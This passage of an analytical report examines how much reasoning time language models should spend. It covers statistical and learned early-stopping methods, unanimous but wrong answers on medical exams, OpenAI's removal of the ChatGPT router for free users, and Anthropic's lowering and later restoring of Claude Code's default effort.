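where *p* is the frequency of the more common answer and *δ* is the acceptable chance of choosing the less common one. The table uses *δ* = 0.05. Its last column shows how many attempts a system needs if it fixes the number in advance and wants the same reliability.

| Split between the two answers | Lead needed | Average attempts | Chance of finding the more frequent answer | Attempts if fixed in advance |
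|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 | 98.8% | 5 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 3 | 4.8 | 98.5% | 11 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 8 | 37 | 96.2% | about 75 |

The rule cuts the number of attempts by about half, but it can make the user wait longer because the attempts run one after another rather than all at once. Drawing them in small batches is a compromise. The rule also spends the most attempts on questions where the model's answers disagree most, and on those questions a narrow win is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

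In practice, nobody knows the split between answers in advance. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, estimate it from the model's answers to similar questions. They need only the typical frequencies, such as 50% for the most common answer and 20% for the next, not which answers will have them. After each attempt, their method calculates the probability that the leading answer is the model's most frequent one and stops when that probability reaches the target.

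The exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the answers seen so far to the expected frequencies, and the number of ways grows explosively with the number of answers. Huang and colleagues therefore keep only three counts: the votes for the leader, the votes for the runner-up, and the votes for everything else combined. They prove that this loses nothing when the target is very strict. As *δ* approaches zero, the average number of attempts approaches

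log(1/*δ*) / ((*p*₁ − *p*₂) × log(*p*₁/*p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the frequencies of the two most common answers, and the exact calculation needs just as many. For a split of 0.6 to 0.4 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives 37, as in the table. Halving the gap between the two answers roughly quadruples the number of attempts.

In a simulation with eight possible answers, the method needed 14.4 attempts on average, 14% fewer than the 16.7 needed by an earlier rule that assumes nothing about the answers' frequencies. These figures are for settings where both found the most frequent answer 97.8% of the time. With a 95% target, the averages were 12.4 and 24.6, but that gap overstates the method's advantage because the earlier rule exceeded the target by more. It found the most frequent answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the new method.

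The savings were larger on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. Huang and colleagues simulated sampling from 40 recorded answers per question and learned the typical frequencies from other questions in the set. With a 99% target, their method used 23 to 32% fewer attempts than the earlier rule for three models, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

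Voting could add little accuracy on these questions. With a 95% target, the method stopped after a single attempt for two of the models, and their accuracy was at most 1.3 points below that of the most thorough vote. The most frequent answer was correct for 87.6% of the questions, while one of the two most frequent was correct for 93.3%. More attempts can't close that gap of almost six points, because they only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues leave open what to do when a model's most frequent answer is false.

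### Stopping inside a single trace

A system can apply the same idea to one long trace by checking whether the model has already settled on an answer. At intervals, it copies the trace so far, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model answer immediately. If this provisional answer stops changing, the rest of the reasoning may be unnecessary.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, checked the model's provisional answer after every sentence and stopped when ten in a row were the same. The rule has no statistical guarantee. They tested it on five open models and five question sets, including Natural Questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The table compares Natural Questions with 100 competition-style mathematics problems from MATH-500.

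| Model | Natural Questions, accuracy (%) | Tokens saved | MATH-500, accuracy (%) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.6 → 12.4 | 29% | 91 → 67 | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35.0 → 38.4 | 37% | 91 → 55 | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20.6 → 22.4 | 21% | 79 → 56 | 58% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50.4 → 54.4 | 34% | 91 → 65 | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 41.6 → 43.0 | 45% | 98 → 59 | 77% |

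All five models became slightly more accurate on the factual questions and much less accurate in mathematics. In a long calculation, a model can presumably repeat the same poor guess for ten sentences before it reaches the result. On Natural Questions, further reasoning was usually unnecessary. Liu and Wang found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B most often settled on its final answer at the very start of the trace.

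They attribute the gains on factual questions to cases in which a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it. Asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B suggested Moira Kelly, which is correct, then wrote that this "doesn't sound right" and ended with Julie Kavner. Their other example is less convincing. The question asks for the king of Kalinga in the Mauryan period, and the reference answer is Ashoka, the Mauryan emperor who conquered Kalinga, so there was good reason to look for another name.

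A much simpler method, asking the models to keep their reasoning short, did about as well. When Liu and Wang tried it, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 0.8 to 4.2 points and the models wrote 28 to 42% fewer tokens. In mathematics, accuracy fell by at most eight points. Liu and Wang also trained a small network to predict from a model's internal states when its answer had settled. This cut token use on Natural Questions by 34 to 48%, again with small gains in accuracy, and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by at most five points.

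Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) took the idea of reading internal states further in *TERMINATOR*. They used another language model to find where the final answer first appears in each of tens of thousands of reasoning traces. At that point, among other changes, the reasoning model's confidence in its next token jumps, "hmm" and "okay" become rarer, and "another" becomes more common. They then trained a classifier, built from a copy of the reasoning model's last layer, to recognize this point as the model writes. The system stops the reasoning when most of the classifier's last ten predictions indicate that the answer has appeared.

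On four sets of mathematics, programming and science questions, this shortened traces by 14 to 55% on average. The average wait on MATH-500 problems fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds for Qwen3-8B and from 43.4 to 18.8 seconds for Qwen3-14B, even though the classifier slowed text generation by about a tenth. The intervals around these averages extend 6 to 14 seconds either way. This method offers no guarantee either. When Nagle and colleagues trained the classifier on only one kind of problem, it often stopped later on other kinds and saved less.

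### A guarantee about the signal

A system that checks a trace often enough may eventually find what looks like a stable run by chance, even if the answer isn't settling. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) limits these false alarms with a method that resembles gambling.

Their signal is the number of checks in a row that have produced the same provisional answer, up to eight, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at each check that the signal is above its own recent average:

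money after *t* checks = (1 + *λ*₁*φ*₁) × (1 + *λ*₂*φ*₂) × … × (1 + *λ*ₜ*φ*ₜ)

Here *φ* is the smoothed signal minus its slow-moving average, and *λ* is the share of the money the gambler bets, which is at most half and depends only on earlier results. If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, the bets don't favor the gambler. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*, however often the system checks. With *α* = 0.1, the system stops when the money reaches ten units, which takes at least six winning bets.

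A second gambler bets that the signal is falling. If that gambler reaches the limit first, the system abstains and passes the question to a fallback. Neither of the other two methods can abstain.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with three models on four sets of mathematics problems. Full reasoning was right 72.6% of the time. When limited to half the tokens, their method was right 57.4% of the time. The best competing method at that limit, which set its thresholds using 50 example problems, was right 44.1% of the time. Without the option of giving up, the gap narrowed to 56.7% against 54.5%. The method is therefore a good way to choose which reasoning to cut, but halving the tokens still lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

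The guarantee covers false alarms in the signal, not wrong answers, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If a model repeats the same false date at every check, the signal really does rise, and the system stops with the wrong answer without violating the guarantee.

### Early stopping in a working service

A company that runs a reasoning model can, even more simply, cut every trace off at the same length. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared such a fixed budget with a learned stopping rule. The rule combines the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in its provisional answer, how long that answer has stayed the same, and how often words such as "wait" appear.

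One of their examples shows why stability alone can mislead. Qwen3-32B had to work out Allen's age ten years from now, which is 109. Its provisional answers over 1,060 tokens of reasoning were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stopped at the first repeated answer would have returned 99. The model first gave the right answer at the check after 512 tokens, so the second half of its reasoning did not change the answer.

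Dong and colleagues call a question lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and early stopping does not. They tested each candidate budget or rule on questions with known answers and accepted it only if they could be 95% confident that it would lose at most 5% of questions. Even a candidate that loses no test questions must be tested on at least 59 to pass, because a candidate with a true loss rate of 5% has a slightly less than 5% chance of losing none of 59.

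Across 15 combinations of model and question set, the learned rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. Stopping on repeated answers alone saved less than the fixed budget in 14 of the 15. The gap between the learned rule and the fixed budget varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 50.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while the fixed budget saved 33.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the learned rule saved 19.2% and the fixed budget saved 33.4%.

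These savings shortened response times in proportion. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, serving 16 requests at once. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget cut the average response time by 40% and the learned rule cut it by 35%. The budget helped most with the longest waits. The slowest tenth of requests took more than 139 seconds with full reasoning, more than 63 with the learned rule, and more than 48 with the budget.

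The learned rule is less attractive to a customer who uses the model through a paid service and must resend the reasoning for every check. When input text cost a quarter as much as output text, a rule with 14 checks saved nothing with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. The fixed budget, which needs only one check, still saved about 25%.

The 5% limit also depends on the questions staying the same. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule or budget on one question set and used it on another, the loss exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 pairings. For example, moving from school arithmetic to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B lost 22% of the questions, and the worst pairing lost half. A company might not notice, because it can only find out whether full reasoning would have been right by running it on a sample of questions with known answers. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average loss back below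 5% in every pairing.

Even when the limit holds, it compares early stopping only with what the model would have answered after full reasoning, so a question that full reasoning gets wrong can't count as a loss. On MMLU-Pro, full reasoning got 18 to 41% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, and much of the saving came from cutting short the reasoning on those questions. Early stopping therefore gives the user answers sooner, with the same number of wrong ones or slightly more.

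### Whether a stable answer is a true one

Of the methods that stop inside a trace, only Liu and Wang's have results on facts that models had to recall without a list of options. At 100 tokens a second, stopping early would let R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer Natural Questions about two seconds sooner per question, not counting the time for the checks, and with slightly higher accuracy. But even the best model with the stopping rule failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and Liu and Wang did not separate abstentions from wrong answers.

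Recognizing the final answer early does not make a model more reliable on obscure facts. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at high effort on SimpleQA, its wrong answers tended to appear early in the trace. A perfect version of the classifier in *TERMINATOR* would stop at that point, saving most of the tokens but returning the same wrong answer.

Agreement between separate attempts is better evidence that an answer is correct than repetition within one trace, because each attempt is generated without access to the others. But all the attempts draw on the same stored knowledge, so they can contain the same mistakes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical exam questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed.

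| Question set | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the sampled answers were unanimous less often, but when they were, they were wrong almost four times out of five. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness on hard questions than on easy ones, and a system that uses only the votes may be unable to distinguish the two.

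Evidence from outside the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. When the researchers retrieved documents with evidence against the unanimous answer and asked the question again, the model changed 14.0 to 26.5% of its wrong answers on the three easier sets, and only 3.3 to 5.5% of its right ones. Telling the model to argue against its own answer, without any documents, changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong answers.

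Testing unanimous answers against counter-evidence is still a weak filter. Suppose 20 out of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, and counter-evidence overturns 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. A system that withheld every overturned answer would catch four errors and lose about three correct answers, and 16 wrong answers would remain.

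## Fast defaults for the public: ChatGPT and Google Search

Most people who use ChatGPT never choose an effort setting, so OpenAI's default largely determines how long the model reasons before it answers. In August 2025 ChatGPT began adjusting the reasoning time automatically for each question. Four months later OpenAI turned this off for people on its free and cheapest plans.

### The router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a group of models with a router that decides which model should handle each question. According to Fortune (2025), the router switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018. He added that outsiders can't see how OpenAI's models work, so GPT-4 may have had a router too.

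A router is meant to give a question more processing time only when that will improve the answer. This is difficult because the router must predict the benefit before the model has answered, from little more than the wording of the question.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said the change had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). Most of these users had evidently not been choosing a reasoning model themselves.

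OpenAI also let users override the router. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes a menu in which "Auto" left the choice to the router, while "Fast" and "Thinking" let users make it themselves. Altman expected most users to want Auto.

### Why free users lost it

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected Thinking. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

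OpenAI's release note, reproduced by Devicebase, attributes the change to a wish to "maximize choice". That explains little, because free users could "still" select Thinking, according to the same note, and so gained no new option. OpenAI gave a clearer reason to the magazine WIRED, saying that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

WIRED also cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. The two explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may both complain and stop coming back. But the claim about daily users rests on this one source, and The Decoder's account includes no figures for the decline.

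Cost was probably also a motive, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats it as the main one. Reasoning takes more computation, and the router had increased free users' use of reasoning at least sevenfold, with no subscription fees to cover the expense.

OpenAI's different treatment of paying users suggests that cost mattered a lot. Plus subscribers also have to wait for a reasoning model, and the router sent far more of them to one, yet they kept the router. They may be more patient or ask harder questions, but they also pay. However, a company worried only about cost could have kept the router and limited how many questions it sent to the slower model. Slow answers are a poor default both because they cost more and because they drive people away.

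The router also sent messages showing signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI defended dropping this function by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests.

### How many errors the router prevented

iphonewalle's *OpenAI Brings Faster, Smarter GPT-5 Model to ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports OpenAI's launch claims that GPT-5's answers with web search were 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and that its answers when thinking were 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. Because the baselines differ, these figures don't show how much more reliable GPT-5's thinking mode is than its fast mode.

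The GPT-5 system card gives major-error rates of 11.6% for the fast model and 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The next table uses these rates to estimate the effect of sending different shares of questions to the thinking model.

| Share of answers from the thinking model | Answers with a major error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 115 |
| 7% | 111 |
| 24% | 100 |
| 100% | 48 |

On these figures, the router prevented about four major errors per 1,000 answers to free users. The true number could be lower, because Altman's percentages seem to count users, and someone who gets one answer from a reasoning model may get several from the fast one. It could be higher, because the router was supposed to pick the questions on which reasoning helps most. Suppose that, on the questions the router sent to the thinking model, the fast model would have made a major error half the time and the thinking model a fifth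 of the time. Sending 7% of questions to the thinking model would then prevent 21 major errors per 1,000 answers.

Whether the wait is worthwhile also depends on which questions get a reasoned answer. If reasoning adds a minute to each answer, users wait about 15 minutes in total for each major error they avoid when the system picks questions at random, but only a little over three minutes with the better selection in the example. Even that shorter wait is worthwhile for a question about drug doses but not for one about a film.

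To find out how changing the default affected reliability, OpenAI would have to compare the errors in free users' answers shortly before and after December 11. In its 2026 announcements, it instead compares new models with old ones.

### Better models at the same speed

The fast models have improved considerably since then. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default, with GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

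The first figure is almost the same as the benefit of thinking in GPT-5, whose thinking model made 53% fewer wrong claims than its fast model on typical prompts. The match is partly a coincidence because the tests used different prompts, but it suggests that a new fast model can reduce errors about as much as a slower mode did, without the wait. Free users may still have lost some accuracy when the router was removed, because the new models would probably make even fewer errors if they reasoned about the hard questions.

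One of OpenAI's examples shows a weakness of instant answers. A user uploads a worked solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks right. The solution contains an algebra mistake and arrives at x = 3. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both begin by telling the user that the work is correct, then substitute 3 into the equation and find that it fails. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake and gets the right answer, (3 + √33)/2. A user who reads only the first line of either reply will believe that the wrong solution is right. A reasoning model could have checked the solution in its trace before replying.

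Users may also check answers less as errors become rarer. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* notes that people may trust the answers more even though the model can still be wrong.

In August 2026 OpenAI changed the defaults again. Plus and Pro users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider that sets how long it thinks, while free and Go users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, Luna's responses were 62% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and Sol's were 68% less likely.

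That measure favors short answers. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of an error, and an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance. OpenAI had trained Sol to leave out unnecessary detail. But brevity probably explains only a small part of the improvement. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, Luna's responses were about 18% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Under the same assumptions, that difference would make responses with an error only about 15% less common.

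OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (2026) shows a wider gap between the free and paid models on other prompts. OpenAI tested the models on fact-heavy conversations and on conversations that users had flagged, and used a language model with web access to look for errors. On both sets, Luna's error rate was about 30% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and Sol's was about 60% lower.

The health results are similar. On the general version of HealthBench, the length-adjusted scores were 55.0 for Sol, 53.3 for Luna and 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. On HealthBench Professional, which covers uses by clinicians, Sol scored 54.0, Luna 44.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant 38.4. The free model scored nearly as well as the paid one on the general test, but well below it on the professional one.

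OpenAI chose difficult prompts for its factual tests and warns that the error rates do not reflect ordinary use. The card's discussion of hallucinations doesn't compare fast and slow settings of the same model, so users of the slider can't tell from it how many errors a higher setting would prevent. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings because they account for the vast majority of use.

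### Who can choose to wait

Free users can press a Think button to give Luna more time to reason, whereas the old router sent hard questions to a more capable model. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* points out that free users therefore no longer reach OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI objected to the suggestion that it was restricting them to a weaker experience, and it is right that Luna is better than the free default it replaced.

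For obscure facts, Think is a poor substitute for the router, because extra time alone can't supply what only the larger model has stored.

OpenAI's pages conflict on which Luna model free users had by the end of October 2026. On October 7, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that the Free and Go plans would start to get GPT-6 Luna the next day, and Kanchwala's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (2026) reported that the rollout included them. But on October 31, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for both plans. The table follows the October 31 page.

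| Plan | Model for instant answers | Options for longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | Think, with the same model |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Medium and High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | Medium, High, Extra High, and Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra |

For business customers, a setting called "Higher intelligence" still controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking on its own when a user has selected Instant. Everyone else decides for themselves with the slider and the Think button. The Decoder doubts that these controls will help much, because users largely ignored the earlier menu of models. To use them well, a person has to recognize when a question is hard for the model. That isn't obvious with factual questions, since a question about an obscure date can be as short and simple as one about a famous date.

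OpenAI has also removed much of the wait before a reasoning model starts to answer. GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings later. But the opening lines are based on less reasoning than the later ones, and, as in the algebra example, a reader may leave before a correction arrives. The release notes don't indicate how often the later text contradicts the earlier text.

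Customers who want long reasoning without a long wait can pay for faster hardware. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that includes faster service for GPT-6 Astra, but only in its Work and Codex products, not in ordinary chat.

### AI Overviews in Google Search

Google Search leaves a model even less time than ChatGPT does. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, summaries by its Gemini models that appear above the usual links. People expect search results almost at once, and many who see an overview only wanted the links. If the summary took a minute, most of them would presumably click on something else first.

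A fast model can still do well under these conditions because it writes from web pages the search engine found. Search helped OpenAI's models far more than reasoning did on SimpleQA's short questions. The same is probably true of AI Overviews, though the SimpleQA results for OpenAI's models don't measure the accuracy of AI Overviews.

The best-known early failures came from the source web pages. Soon after the launch, an overview advised people to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Google blamed such errors mostly on misread queries, misread pages and topics with little good information online, and much less on invented facts. It then limited the use of satire and forum posts and showed overviews for fewer kinds of query, changes that don't require a model to reason for longer while the user waits.

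When Google Search shows no overview, it is abstaining, but the user loses very little because the ordinary links are still there. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" usually leaves the user with nothing to read. Google can therefore require stronger evidence before showing an answer than a chatbot reasonably could, without slowing the page down.

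## Claude Code's default effort, lowered and restored

OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users faster answers by default, and Anthropic tried something similar with professional programmers. Its programming tool, Claude Code, runs a Claude model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs tests, sometimes for many minutes per task. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort setting to shorten the wait. Users complained, and five weeks after the change Anthropic began to raise the setting again.

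The main source is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026. It covers three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring, but only the lower default effort was a deliberate trade of quality for speed.

### From high to medium and back

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort by default. The model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and this used up customers' usage allowances. In internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" with much less latency on most tasks, and avoided the occasional very long waits. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4.

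Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector to make the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Customers had told the company they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Anthropic dates the reversal to April 7. According to its *Changelog*, that day's release raised the default effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay by usage or through a cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers did not get high effort by default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026).

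The freezes came from a few very long waits, but the lower default reduced reasoning on ordinary tasks too. The display was also part of the problem. In mid-April, Anthropic changed Claude Code to show hints about the model's thinking sooner during long operations, which makes a long wait look less like a crash without reducing the model's reasoning.

### Two other faults in the same weeks

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to it later. On March 26 Anthropic tried to make sessions resume faster after an idle hour by deleting the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the tool kept deleting it on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would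 otherwise have kept in a cache. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

On April 16 Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot, and added an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions, such as opening a file, and at most 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

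The table shows which problems were present at which time.

| Dates in 2026 | Medium effort by default | Bug that deleted reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 – April 6 | Yes | In sessions left idle for an hour | No |
| April 7–9 | Pro and Max only | In sessions left idle for an hour | No |
| April 10–15 | Pro and Max only | No | No |
| April 16–20 | Pro and Max only, on the 4.6 models | No | Yes |

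A developer's experience therefore depended on the date, the plan, the model and whether they had taken a break from working. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Many of its staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated changes also hid the deletion bug during testing, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

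Customers could not easily isolate the cause either. Those who manually chose high effort avoided the lower default but not the bug. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained in April that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated mistakes even at max effort. The lower default can't explain his complaint, but the bug might.

The most detailed outside evidence has a similar problem. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to edit files more often without reading them first, and that it made more mistakes. But the shift began in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default, so some of it must have another cause. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread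 part of the data because Anthropic had started hiding the full reasoning trace from users.

### Complaints about disclosure

Many users felt that Anthropic had made the change quietly. According to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Cherny replied that Anthropic had lowered the default because users said Claude consumed too many tokens, and that it had notified users through a pop-up in Claude Code. A spokesperson added that the change was in the changelog.

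The release note supports Anthropic on this point. A copy in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* announces the new default, explains how to change it and describes medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". However, it doesn't mention that Anthropic's tests had found slightly lower intelligence at that setting.

The dispute continued after the April 23 report. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some users said the company had "gaslit" them by first suggesting that nothing was wrong. Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency and told Fortune that it had fully documented the technical causes.

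Users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut reasoning to save it. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has said that it never deliberately degrades its models. Its stated reasons are plausible, since the long waits were real. But lower effort speeds up answers, saves customers' allowances and saves Anthropic computing power, so outsiders can't tell from the change alone which of these mattered most.

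### How much a default decides

Most users stayed on medium effort, although Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that they could change it. Some were presumably satisfied, while others may have ignored the notices or not connected a disappointing result with the setting. The people who complained were not necessarily typical, and Anthropic published no survey of the rest. In mid-April, Pro subscribers using the desktop version of Claude or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, could not change the default.

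Even experienced users may find it hard to choose well, because the same setting name can mean different things on different models. *Model configuration* explains that Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model. By November 2026 high was the default on most models, but medium was again the default on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 at medium does at least as well as Opus 5 at high on Anthropic's coding and office tests, and that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn at the same setting. The new medium therefore differs from the one users rejected in March.

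A general effort preference saved for older models doesn't carry over to Opus 5.5 either, so users who chose high effort for everything may start at medium without noticing, unless they select high again.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) advises people to keep the default for most tasks. This is reasonable if the company has tested the default well, but it also means that Anthropic's choice of default affects the work of most users.

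### Code quality and factual errors

Anthropic never published how far quality fell between high and medium effort, and the 3% figure is for the length limit. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the lower default from the effects of the other faults. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Because the tests compare different models and the results are nearly equal, they provide little evidence about a decline in March.

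The case is good evidence that many programmers noticed and disliked Claude Code's behavior during these weeks, and weaker evidence that lower effort was the main reason. It is not evidence that Claude made more false statements about the world, and Anthropic did not publish a rate of factual errors at either effort setting.

According to Anthropic, a higher effort setting in coding makes Claude think longer, read more files, run more tests and check more of its work. The files and test results give the model information it didn't have before, so high effort can help programmers in a way that it can't help someone asking a closed-book question.

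Anthropic's advice for fixing mistakes follows the same division. It recommends raising the effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and picking a larger model if Claude had all the relevant material, clearly tried and still failed. When Claude calls a function that doesn't exist in a software library, the invented name comes from patterns learned in training. More thought alone may not correct the error, but running the code or reading the library's documentation can.

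### Why programmers preferred to wait

OpenAI removed ChatGPT's automatic router for free users partly because, it said, those users preferred quick chat. Many Claude Code users asked for more effort, even if responses took longer. They pay for the tool, use it for work and often have to fix its mistakes themselves.

A mistake can take up much more of a programmer's time than a slow answer. Suppose medium effort saves 30 seconds on each task but makes two more tasks in 100 fail. Over 100 tasks, it saves 50 minutes. If each extra failure takes 25 minutes to find and fix, that saving is gone. If each takes an hour, the programmer loses 70 minutes overall.

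Small losses of quality can also add up within a long task. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistake is corrected, the whole task succeeds 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Real tools catch some of their own mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but a "slightly" less intelligent setting could still feel much worse to someone who gives it long tasks.

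Complaints are a better guide to what programmers need than to what the public needs. Programmers can do other work while Claude Code runs, and they often learn from a failed test that something is wrong. A member of the public who asks ChatGPT a quick question usually waits for the answer and may never find out that it was false. The public may therefore complain more about delays than about errors, even when the errors matter more.

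### Buying speed without reducing effort

The main developers also sell faster runs of the same model, separately from the effort setting. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code describes a mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at a higher price and recommends it for work such as live debugging. Users can combine it with any effort level.

The table gives prices for early December 2026 in dollars per million tokens. The sources are Anthropic, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* and, for Google's model, Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026).

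| Service | Model | Input | Output | Stated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fast mode | Claude Fable 5.2 | 16 | 80 | Up to 2.5 times standard |
| Anthropic, Fast mode | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 40 | Up to 2.5 times standard |
| OpenAI, Fast mode | GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 | 80 | No guaranteed speed |
| OpenAI, Fast mode | GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 20 | No guaranteed speed |
| OpenAI, Fast mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 40 | Up to 2.5 times standard |
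| Google, Priority | Gemini 4 Argon | 7.20 | 36 | Seconds, against seconds to minutes |

Faster service now usually costs about double the standard price. Google's *Priority inference* gives a premium of 75 to 100%. Google mainly moves the request ahead of others in the queue, while Anthropic makes the model write faster. Google handles priority requests above a customer's limit at the standard speed and price.

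When Anthropic introduced Fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged up to six times the standard rate, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The price fell to double the standard rate with the release of Opus 4.8 in May, according to claudefa.st's *Fast mode*.

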